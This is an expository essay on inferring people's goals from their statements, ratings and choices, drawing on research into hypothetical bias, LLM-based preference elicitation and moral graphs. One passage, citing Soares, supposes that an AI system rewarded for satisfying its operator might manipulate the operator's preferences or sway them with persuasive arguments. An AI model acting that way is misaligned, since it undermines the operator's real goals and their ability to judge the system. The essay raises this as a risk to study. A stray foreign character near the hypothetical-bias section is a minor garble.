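Suppose the client who viewed a flat on a Sunday cares only about quiet and light. She gives that flat 5, believing it is quiet, and gives 2 to an equally light flat where she can hear the main road. An agent who knows about the building site, but forgets that she doesn't, sees two light, noisy flats with different scores. He may average the scores and conclude that light is worth 3.5 to her, and he learns nothing about how much she values quiet. An agent who models her beliefs can work out that quiet and light together are worth 5 and light alone is worth 2, so quiet is worth 3. He can then tell that the Sunday flat is really worth 2 to her, because it is light but noisy.

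Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the scores determine the true value of every possible run. One way to guarantee this is to collect scores for a wide enough variety of things that the features of every possible run are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believed she saw. If the model isn't complete, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the weights that would keep all her scores the same but alter the value of some possible run. Prior knowledge can reduce this ambiguity. In one of their examples, a child's scores for four stories determine four weights, but three stories are enough if the builder already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

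Their example of a programmer's mistake is more worrying. She scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a security hole, her scores would be the same whatever weight she gave to security holes, and a learner could conclude that she likes them. If she also scores a fifth piece and spots a security hole in it, the ambiguity disappears, even though she is still wrong about the other one. So people can make some mistakes, as long as they recognise each kind of fault at least sometimes and the builder knows when they failed to.

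This last requirement is hard to meet. A belief model is only useful if it is easier to know than the goal. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" fits any evaluator, but specifying how much goodness each run contains requires solving the original problem. However, Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and Forré add that the builder's features needn't match the evaluator's, as long as they can express every combination of values and scores that hers can.

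In practice, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activations of a large pretrained model. The builder would give the model what the evaluator saw and fit weights that turn its activations into her scores. He would then give a model the full record of the run and apply the same weights. This works only if the model's activations represent what the evaluator believes, including her mistakes. If she lacks information, the builder can withhold the same information from the model. If she has the information but can't follow it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might make similar mistakes. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments on it. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing the activations that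 the weights depend on.

### From ratings to requests

Both papers deal with evaluative feedback: comparisons in one, and in the other an exact score for everything the evaluator sees. Applying them to free speech is an extension that neither makes. A request depends on beliefs too, however, and the speaker model can average over what the speaker might believe, b:

P(u | θ) = Σ_b P(u | θ, b) P(b)

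Suppose that before the client asks for the top floor, the agent thinks she is equally likely to want a view or quiet. Clients who want a view ask for the top floor with probability 0.8. Clients who want quiet also ask for it with probability 0.8 if they think it is the quietest floor, but with probability 0.1 if they know that the lift machinery is up there. If the agent assumes that clients know about the machinery, her request leads him to give quiet a probability of 0.11. If he assumes that half of them don't know, the probability is 0.36, and if he is sure that this client doesn't, it is 0.50. At 0.11, he probably wouldn't think to mention the machinery, though hearing about it might make her change her request.

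He also cannot tell from the request alone which error he is making, because a client who wants a view and a misinformed client who wants quiet use the same words. But he can at least compare her beliefs about the building with the facts, which he cannot do with her goal.

### When speakers want something besides being understood

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. It would lead the approval-seeker to say she wants to exercise more. In a related problem, preference falsification, people publicly misrepresent what they want because they expect disapproval or punishment for the truth. At a tenants' meeting, 20 people may speak up for a roof garden because each thinks the others want one. If people who privately oppose the garden would have spoken up for it as readily as those who want it, the 20 speeches are no evidence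 that anyone wants it. People also answer strategically, to change what the listener does. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, note that shoppers may distort their answers if they suspect the answers will influence future prices.

In the Rational Speech Acts framework, a motive of this kind becomes a second term in what the speaker maximises:

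S₁(u | θ) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(θ | u) − C(u) + λ · A(u)])

A(u) is how much statement u achieves for the speaker besides informing the listener, such as making her look good, and λ is how much she cares about that. The speakers who called a one-star cake "not amazing" were balancing an aim of this kind against informing the listener.

Suppose a client wants either quiet or low rent, with equal probability, and can say "quiet" or "cheap". A literal listener assigns probability 0.9 to the goal that the word names. Let α be 1, let the cost of both words be 0, and let A be 1 for "quiet" and 0 for "cheap". If λ is 0, a client who says "quiet" wants it with probability 0.90. If λ is 2.2, clients who want low rent say "quiet" half the time, and the probability falls to 0.66. The same motive makes the embarrassing answer, "cheap", more credible. The probability that a client who says it wants low rent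 rises from 0.90 to 0.98, because clients who want quiet now rarely say "cheap".

But what is λ? A simpler version, in which the client names a sum of money, shows why her statements can't answer this. Let θ be the most that she would really pay each month for a quieter flat, and u what she says she would pay. Suppose that inaccuracy costs her (u − θ)²/2 and that naming a higher figure gains her λu, because it makes her look like a serious client. She does best by saying:

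u = θ + λ

If she says £200, she may be willing to pay £200 and have no other motive, or be willing to pay £150 and add £50 for effect. If she thinks the agent will pass her answer to the landlord, λ may well be negative, and she may be willing to pay £230. Repeating "£200" wouldn't help the agent choose between these possibilities, which is a small example of the impossibility theorem.

Changing the audience shows the agent only how λ differs between settings. If she tells him £200 and writes £170 on an anonymous form, he learns that λ differs by £30 between the two, but not that it is zero on the form. To find its size, he needs a case in which he can assume the motive is absent, and economists have usually looked for one by making people pay.

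### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. They have studied it for decades, partly because governments use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as a protected landscape.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found that stated values were 2.60 times real ones on average, but the median ratio was only 1.35. The ratios ran from 0.76 to just over 25, so a few extreme results account for much of the average. They concluded that the意 widespread belief among economists that people overstate by a factor of two or three gives a misleading impression. Their 83 comparisons came from 28 studies, chosen from 59 that reported both stated and real values. They kept only studies that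 measured both in money and by the same method, so that differences between methods would not be mistaken for differences between what people said and what they did.

Later analyses disagree on the size of the overstatement. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of consumer goods and found an average overstatement of 21%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, puts it at a factor of two. If our client says £200, correcting for overstatement gives between £77 (using the average from Murphy and colleagues) and £165 (using Schmidt and Bijmolt's). The agent should consider what the studies measured before using any of these figures. For example, the median stated value in the data of Murphy and colleagues was only about $7, and both their analysis and Schmidt and Bijmolt's found more overstatement for more valuable goods.

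These ratios also reflect more than motives. A person answering a hypothetical question can ignore her budget, or may not have thought about the product for long. Murphy and colleagues found no accepted theory of the bias, and their evidence about motives is ambiguous. People overstated more in group settings such as classrooms, where others might have influenced them, but most of those participants were students, and the analysis could not separate the effect of the setting from the effect of using students. Murphy and colleagues also found weak evidence that people overstate more for public goods, as one would expect if people like to seem public-spirited.

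Murphy and colleagues treat the real payment as the truth, and they state this normative assumption openly. It seems reasonable when someone is buying an electric juicer, but less so when she can't afford what she wants, because her payment reflects her bank balance as much as her goal.

### How well the remedies work

The most direct way to get honest answers is to attach real stakes to them, and economists have designed procedures in which people do best by telling the truth. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a person names the most she would pay for something, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy at that price; otherwise she can't buy. Her figure affects only whether she buys, not the price, so she gains nothing by misstating it. Suppose a lamp is worth £20 to her. If she says £30 and the price is £25, she has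 to pay £5 more than the lamp is worth to her. If she says £15 and the price is £18, she misses the chance to buy it for £2 less than it is worth to her.

Real stakes require somebody to have the thing ready to sell, and many goals can't be sold. An experimenter can sell a lamp, but not a change of career. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) warns against dropping real stakes just because hypothetical answers have turned out similar on average. Similar averages don't show that people would respond in the same way to a change in the conditions. For example, clients might name the same average rent with and without real money involved, but news of a building site might change their answers by different amounts in the two cases.

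Where real stakes aren't possible, researchers can change how they ask. A common technique, known as cheap talk, is to tell people about hypothetical bias before they answer. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 studies and found that it lowers stated values by about 20% on average, although individual studies had reported mixed results. But a lower answer isn't always more accurate. A 20% cut would roughly cancel a 21% overstatement, but it would leave a doubled figure 60% too high and make an honest person's answer 20% too low.

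An earlier analysis, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), found that cheap talk, choice experiments, asking people afterwards how certain they are, and persuading them that their answers will have consequences all helped reduce the bias. The last method could backfire with a strategic speaker, who has no reason to distort her answer until she thinks it matters.

Schmidt and Bijmolt call questioning "indirect" when people choose between whole products and researchers work out from those choices what each feature is worth. In their analysis, this method overstated what people really paid by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Marketing textbooks recommend it over asking for a price outright, partly because it should make strategic answers harder. Murphy and colleagues had found less bias with choice-based methods, but their category also included simple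 yes-or-no questions about a price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt count as direct.

Another form of indirect questioning hides the individual's answer. In the classic version, each client privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise truthfully answers "Is money your main worry?" If 70% say yes, the agency can infer that 50% of clients said yes because of the coin and the other 20% came from the half who answered truthfully, so money is the main worry for about 40%. This removes much of the reason to lie, provided that people trust the coin. But the agency learns little about any one client, since a yes raises the probability that money is her main worry only from 0.40 to 0.57. The method protects her by making her answer weaker evidence, so it suits a pollster better than an assistant that has to serve one person.

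Anonymity also removes only some motives for misreporting. A shy client no longer has an audience to worry about, but a client who wants to keep rents down has just as much reason to understate on an unsigned form.

### Telling a machine instead of a person

People might be less shy about money with software than with a letting agent. The recent evidence is about interviews, and most of it concerns how people feel, not whether they state different preferences. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes two rounds of telephone surveys in which an AI interviewer asked about personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer, but few were more comfortable with it (none in the first round and six in the second). *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, concludes that comparing them with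 human interviewers will take considerably more work.

*MimiTalk* (2025) is more relevant to the question because it compares what people said to AI and human interviewers. Participants were more candid with the AI on sensitive subjects such as academic integrity and the unethical use of AI, which fits the idea that λ is smaller when no person is listening. But participants also expressed more trust in AI to the AI interviewer (40–80%, against 30–70% with a human). They may have been more candid about their trust too, or they may have been polite to the AI.

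## Asking for reasons and asking follow-up questions

A letting agent can ask a client questions to learn more than she volunteers. If her own remarks fit two goals equally well, a good question can help him tell which one she has. But a bad question can get her to agree with something she doesn't think, or give her an idea she didn't have before.

### Choosing the most informative question

A method that dates from the 1950s scores each possible question by its expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty about the goal the answer should remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits when the listener is certain and 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. For a question x with possible answers y:

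EIG(x) = H[P(θ)] − E_y H[P(θ | y, x)]

The listener starts with his present uncertainty about the goal and subtracts the uncertainty he expects to have left after the answer, averaged over the answers he might hear. An equivalent formula is often easier to use:

EIG(x) = H[P(y | x)] − E_θ H[P(y | θ, x)]

In this form, a good question is one whose answer the listener can't predict now but could predict if he knew the goal. The term P(y | θ, x) is the same speaker model as before, applied to answers to a particular question.

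Suppose the agent thinks a client is equally likely to care most about quiet or about low rent, and he has time for one question:

| Question | Says yes if she wants low rent | Says yes if she wants quiet | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is money your main worry?" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| "Would you put up with more noise to save £100 a month?" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 bits |

He expects a yes to each question half the time, so the first term of the formula is 1 bit for both. If he knew her goal, he would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her answer on money and 0.72 bits about her answer on noise, so he asks about money.

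But suppose that only half of the clients who want low rent will admit that money is their main worry. The money question then gives only 0.15 bits of information. The noise question still gives 0.28, assuming that clients don't find it embarrassing, so the agent has asked the less informative question. He also trusts the answer too much. If the client says no, his model puts the probability that she wants quiet at 0.90, when it should be 0.64. If his rule is to stop asking once he is 90% sure, he would stop there and show her expensive flats.

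The formula also gives equal weight to every bit of information, whether or not it matters. Soares imagined a system that has learned from examples that happy people are valuable, and that asks its programmers to clear up what the examples left open. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy-looking figures need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. One remedy is to score a question by how much the answer should improve the decision. The agent needn't ask the client about balconies if he would show her the same flats whatever she said.

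### Language models as interviewers

Language models can write the questions as well as propose the possible goals. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried the simplest version: they told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, without any calculation. Their 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for others to judge. Other participants described their preferences in a short paragraph, and some in the articles task labelled existing examples.

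GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. On a measure that rewarded learning quickly, GPT-4's questioning beat the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons. Li and colleagues had only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, and the advantage of questioning over other methods was statistically significant for articles and email addresses but not for the bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph. The paragraphs could also be wrong, as when one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

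Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the calculation. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program tracks how much weight the reader might give each feature and chooses the comparison between two kinds of article that has the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turns that comparison into an ordinary question. About 40 people used each version of the system, and Handa and colleagues tested its predictions on 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN did better than versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions or made the predictions, and better than a version in which people had to interpret the bare features themselves. One person whom GPT-4 had questioned without the calculation complained that it seemed to have its own "agenda" and ignored much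 of what they said.

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and the rankings predicted their choices poorly. The researchers took this as a warning against relying on what people write about their own preferences. However, OPEN's predictions also got worse when its learned weights were reduced to a ranking. The poor predictions were therefore partly due to the ranking format, which doesn't record how much more one feature matters than the next.

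*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system in which a language model also supplies the candidate goals. The model proposes many possibilities, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then suggests questions and estimates how a person with each candidate goal would answer them, and the system asks the question with the highest expected gain. The paper's example is the game 20 Questions, at a point where the player knows that the answer is a man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01. The second answer is almost as hard to predict as the first, but the question scores low because knowing who the man is would hardly help to predict it.

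Models using this method won 20 Questions more often than models simply asked to play, by an average of 37.4 percentage points across several language models and subjects. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations. The improvement in 20 Questions is large partly because the unaided models kept poor track of earlier answers. Even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that those answers had ruled out, and it did so more as the game went on. The method may help newer models less.

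In 20 Questions, though, the answer is fixed and the other player has no reason to mislead. When a client who is shy about money says it isn't her main worry, a system that discards goals that conflict with her answers may rule out low rent. It would then never choose a question to find out whether she wants low rent. To prevent this, the builder has to make the model that predicts answers allow for shyness.

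Follow-up questions can also establish what people mean by their words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short descriptions of how an AI system should behave, from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Of these people, 49% asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. (The 49% is approximate because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately.) But some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. A system that recorded only "truthfulness" for all of them would have missed this disagreement, which one more question to each person might have revealed.

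### From a position to a values card

Asking people why they want something is harder than asking what they mean, because the first answer is often a rule or a slogan. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview designed to get past that answer. The paper defines a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, and counts only what matters to her in itself. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for them to talk. Only the intimacy reflects a value, since being open is just a practical condition.

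A chatbot based on GPT-4 conducts the interview. It usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to when she makes the kind of choice she is describing. If she answers with a rule, it may ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If she is stuck, it can ask for a story from her own life, or what somebody she admires would pay attention to. It then writes a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of the things she pays attention to. She can ask for changes until she is satisfied.

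Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how ChatGPT should respond to one of three users: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got a card.

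To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues built a "moral graph". GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the kind of situation it applied to. For example, participants thought that a parent who went from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had learned something about motivation. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A also count towards D.

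Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These are good results for a process meant to win public acceptance, but they are weaker evidence that it can infer people's goals, because none of these ratings measures whether a card matches what its owner chooses.

Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants which values would be wise to apply to their chosen request. Participants picked values written for that request 38.2% of the time and values written for the other requests 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. But the cards may also be so broad that they fit almost anything, in which case they would be little help in inferring what a particular person wants.

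The one full interview they publish shows how much the chatbot can contribute. A woman began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Her card, "Religious Adherence", listed "feelings of loyalty and blessing", though she had mentioned neither. It also said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, whatever those were. She approved the card on the condition that it applied only to Christians, since she couldn't encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot explained that the card was only about her own interactions with ChatGPT, asked her again, and accepted "Yes but only with fellow Christians".

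### Was that the real reason?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a card is harder to fake than a slogan, because people have to live by a value to learn what it directs their attention to. But a sincere person can still invent a reason on the spot, as participants in the choice blindness experiments did when they explained why they had chosen faces they hadn't picked.

How much an agent can learn from a stated reason depends on how often people come up with a plausible reason instead of reporting their real one. Suppose a client picks a flat that is quiet and has a large kitchen, and the agent thinks each feature is equally likely to have decided the choice. She says she chose it for the quiet. If all clients try to report their real reasons and get them right 90% of the time, her answer raises the probability that quiet decided it from 0.50 to 0.90. If all clients come up with a plausible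 reason, and 60% say quiet regardless of what decided their choice, the probability stays at 0.50. If half of clients do each, it rises to 0.68.

A stated reason can describe how someone chose in the past or how they want to choose now, and the two may differ. In the published interview, the chatbot asked a woman about a difficult decision, and she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. Her card therefore describes the opposite of what guided her then, but it may still accurately state the standard she holds now, which is arguably what ChatGPT should go by when it talks to her. A system that uses reasons to explain past choices should discount hers heavily, while one that uses them to infer how she would like to choose in future has less cause to.

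In either case, the agent can test a reason by using it to predict the client's choices. If she chose the flat for its quiet, she should tend to prefer a quiet flat with a small kitchen to a noisy one with a large kitchen. One such choice proves little, since she might want quiet but still refuse a kitchen below a certain size. But a reason that never helps him predict her choices isn't much use to him.

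### Putting the inference into words

A system can also suggest a reason itself and let the person correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) develops a way to do this for models that learn from choices. Such models face a version of the agent's problem, because any two options differ in many ways. If a student chose Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that she liked the small classes, but a standard statistical model has no basis for ruling out that she liked Brown's earlier place in the alphabet.

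Their method has a language model write reasons someone might choose each option in many pairs, then condense them into a short list of dimensions. The list for films has ten, including emotional depth and humour. The method also links each dimension to a direction in the numerical representation that the preference model learns from. The preference model can then learn only along those directions, so what it learns can be described in ordinary words.

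Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. After every choice, one group saw three statements about what the choice suggested they liked, and could keep or remove each one. Another group could move each statement along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". A third group only made choices. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted choices that it hadn't learned from:

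| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding "keep or remove" | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding the five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Every figure except the −0.7 is statistically significant. The largest gains came from restricting the model to dimensions people might plausibly care about, before anyone made corrections. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage faded as it saw more.

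Participants consistently preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even where the corrections didn't help. Those who kept or removed statements about films clearly favoured the corrected profile over the one based only on their choices, although it predicted their choices no better. Some of that preference is unsurprising, because they had just approved many of the statements in the profile. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because participants judged profiles made with the settings used in the experiment, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers tuned afterwards. Even so, a builder shouldn't treat a user's agreement with an inference as confirmation that it is right.

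A person's corrections can be more informative than her agreement. Suppose the agent asks, "So quiet matters most to you?" and clients who want quiet say yes 95% of the time, while clients who want low rent say yes 60% of the time, out of politeness or because they don't want to discuss money. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, a yes raises the probability of quiet only to 0.61, but a no raises the probability of low rent to 0.89. The agent would learn more from a yes if he made it easier to say no, for instance by mentioning rent and location in the same question. The five-step scale may do something similar by offering several answers besides agreement. It helped in both experiments, but "keep or remove" helped more with the dilemmas, so it isn't clear which format is better.

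### When the question changes the goal

The calculations so far assume that the client wants the same thing before and after the agent speaks. Choudhury and colleagues make this assumption explicit by using a single P(θ) that doesn't depend on the question the system asks. The assumption is false for people who construct a preference when asked about it.

Soares saw a danger in this as well as a source of error. If a system scores well by satisfying its operator's preferences, changing those preferences may be easier than satisfying them as they are. Forbidding the system to influence the operator doesn't work, because even its questions influence the operator. He also worried about asking people to judge arguments. If a very capable system searches for the most persuasive moral argument it can find and then asks someone whether it is valid, a yes may show only that the argument was persuasive.

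The moral graph has a mild version of this problem. GPT-4 wrote stories meant to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether the change was a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody has measured how much. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from people's conversations.

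Their published interview also contains some plainly leading questions. The chatbot asked the woman whether consulting the Bible made her feel "more confident in your decisions" and "more aligned with your values". She said it did, in almost the same words. She may well have meant it, but the agent learns little from an answer that repeats the question.

Only one study in this group directly tested whether questioning changes people's judgments, and it found no effect. Li and colleagues compared people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written a paragraph instead, and the two groups said yes to each test case about equally often. This is reassuring about five minutes of fairly neutral questions, but individuals' judgments could have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the group figures. The study also didn't test questions that push people one way. Participants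 reported that the questioning had raised considerations they hadn't thought of, which is a kind of influence, though often a welcome one, since a client may be glad that the agent asked about damp.

Predictive accuracy can't show whether a question has changed people's goals in an unwelcome way. Suppose that half of a rental agent's 100 clients want quiet and half want low rent, and that his opening question persuades 20 of those who want low rent that they want quiet instead. All 100 then answer him truthfully, and 70 say quiet. He predicts every later choice correctly, and each client tells him that he has understood her perfectly. To find out what his question did, he would have to compare these clients with similar ones whom he asked differently or didn't ask at all.

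## Combining statements with choices

A letting agent who doubts a client's account of what she wants can compare it with the flats she applies for. If she says that quiet matters most but applies only for flats on main roads, either her account is wrong or he has misunderstood it. He can also learn from her choices about preferences she hasn't managed to put into words. She may not know what a second bedroom is worth to her, but if she accepts one for an extra £80 a month and refuses one for an extra £150, her limit is probably between the two. Her statements, in turn, can cover choices she hasn't faced. For example, she can rule out living above a pub without ever viewing a flat above one.

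The planner produces a person's choices as well as her statements, and it can go wrong as easily in either. The client may have picked the main road because she could afford nothing else, because she viewed the flat on a quiet Sunday, or because she was tired of looking. The impossibility theorem applies to her choices as much as to her words. Much of the research on introspection and hypothetical bias treats choices as the truth and checks statements against them, but the agent has to decide how far to trust each as evidence of her goal.

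### Thirteen gambles and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence. Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each subject then wrote a prompt in ordinary language, instructing an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the prompt page and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on one of these new choices or on one an AI made for them, so they had good reason to choose carefully and write a helpful prompt.

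Ellis and Huang then gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, different information about each subject and counted how many of the new choices it predicted:

| What the AI knew about the subject | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The prompt the subject wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
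| All 13 choices | 74% |

Claude was right 65% of the time with no information about the subject. The subject's own prompt added six percentage points to that, and the subject's choices added nine. The three-point difference is statistically significant and held for both easy and difficult pairs, but it is small, less than half a question out of 13. Claude seems to have made good use of the choices, because a standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored a similar 75%.

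Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from difficult pairs of lotteries or from pairs that test for a common kind of inconsistency. Choices from easy pairs revealed little about the subjects, because one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout.

### Why the prompts fell short

The prompts that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Words such as "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's prompts, while the subjects more often wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

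Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into prompts. That is probably part of the explanation, but Claude wrote its prompts from the choices, so they were summaries of those choices. Some subjects may not have known how they chose, and others may not have bothered to write more. The gap between the two methods was smaller for subjects whose prompts resembled Claude's, but this resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

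The choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, the prompt did for 28%, and the two did equally well for 27%. With only 13 questions, one lucky prediction can move someone from one group to another, so people probably differ less than these percentages suggest.

Some of the differences were related to the Allais paradox, in which someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the preference shouldn't change. Ellis and Huang counted up to four inconsistencies of this general kind for each subject. Among the quarter of subjects who showed none, prompts and choices did about equally well. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the prompt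 and 2.6 points for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Someone can easily say that they want the higher average payout, but they may not think to mention that they would accept a lower one for certainty.

Ellis and Huang had subjects decide whether an AI should act on their choices or on their prompt. Among those for whom the decision made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate method, which is not significantly better than chance. Most subjects (82%) picked the method they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users decide which evidence the system should rely on therefore doesn't solve the problem.

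The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI. The exception was that GPT predicted only 71% of choices with the prompts it wrote, no better than with the prompts the subjects wrote. It predicted 74% with Claude's prompts, so GPT evidently had more trouble writing a good prompt than using one.

### What gambles can't show about values

The test favours choices, because the researchers scored both methods by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If a subject was hasty in both rounds, an AI that learned her haste from the first round would do well in the second. A prompt that accurately described how she would choose on reflection would count as a failure.

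Gambles also lack most of what makes people's values hard to infer. Every outcome was a sum of money, the screen showed all the odds, and hardly anyone has reason to be embarrassed about preferring one lottery to another. None of this is true for someone deciding whether to move closer to her mother, and she won't make that decision 13 times. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) or social desirability bias may make it unclear which preferences are the true ones. Their experiment is good evidence about predicting choices that involve small financial risks, but it can't show whether a system should trust people's actions over their stated values.

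*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a more everyday task. Fifty people compared pairs of situations in which they had to write an email, and chose the one in which they would rather have an AI draft it. The situations varied in urgency, writing effort, the importance of the recipient and whether the email was routine. Over 750 comparisons, people favoured help with emails that took more effort, and urgency made no reliable difference. Yet when they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

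Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong, because people ranked urgency and effort almost level, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Relying on the rankings also made predictions only modestly worse. Weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of the comparisons, weights based on people's choices predicted 61.3%, and counting all four factors equally predicted 58.9%. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave as they chose and in 66% of their comments at the end, but this increase doesn't show a large distortion of memory, because the final comments covered nearly three times as many themes each. As a share of all the themes people mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%.

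### Treating every signal as a choice

To combine a person's statements with her choices, a builder needs to put them on a common scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed doing this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by treating everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. When she compares two routes, the options are the two routes. When she switches the robot off, the options are to switch it off or let it continue. When she speaks, the options are everything she might have said.

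The second ingredient is a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. Nobody can score the sentence "avoid the rug" directly, but the goal gives a score to each route that avoids the rug. If c is the option the person took and R is the reward function that goes with goal θ, then in the simplest case:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ she had, including the one she took. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option, much as α did for speakers in the Rational Speech Acts framework.

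Jeon and colleagues show that, for language, this is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. The same method works for evidence that people give unintentionally. If the shoes by a front door are in neat pairs, somebody probably took the trouble to arrange them, so a cleaning robot should leave them that way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has since used the method to define six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions.

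Once every signal has a likelihood, the builder can multiply them:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = P₁(c₁ | θ) × … × Pₙ(cₙ | θ)

Each signal has its own options, grounding function and β. The multiplication is correct only if the signals are independent given the goal, meaning that one signal would not help someone who already knew the goal to predict another.

Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for working out the details. Words may likewise be more useful at first and choices later, as they were in the flight-booking games. An agent might let a client describe what she wants first, then show her pairs of flats that differ in ways she hasn't mentioned.

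### How far to trust each signal

Suppose a financial adviser thinks that a new client is equally likely to be cautious or bold with her savings. She says, "I don't like taking risks," and he thinks cautious clients are four times as likely to say this as bold ones. She then chooses between funds twice and takes the riskier one both times. He thinks bold clients are twice as likely as cautious ones to make each of these choices. The odds that she is cautious are:

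4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1

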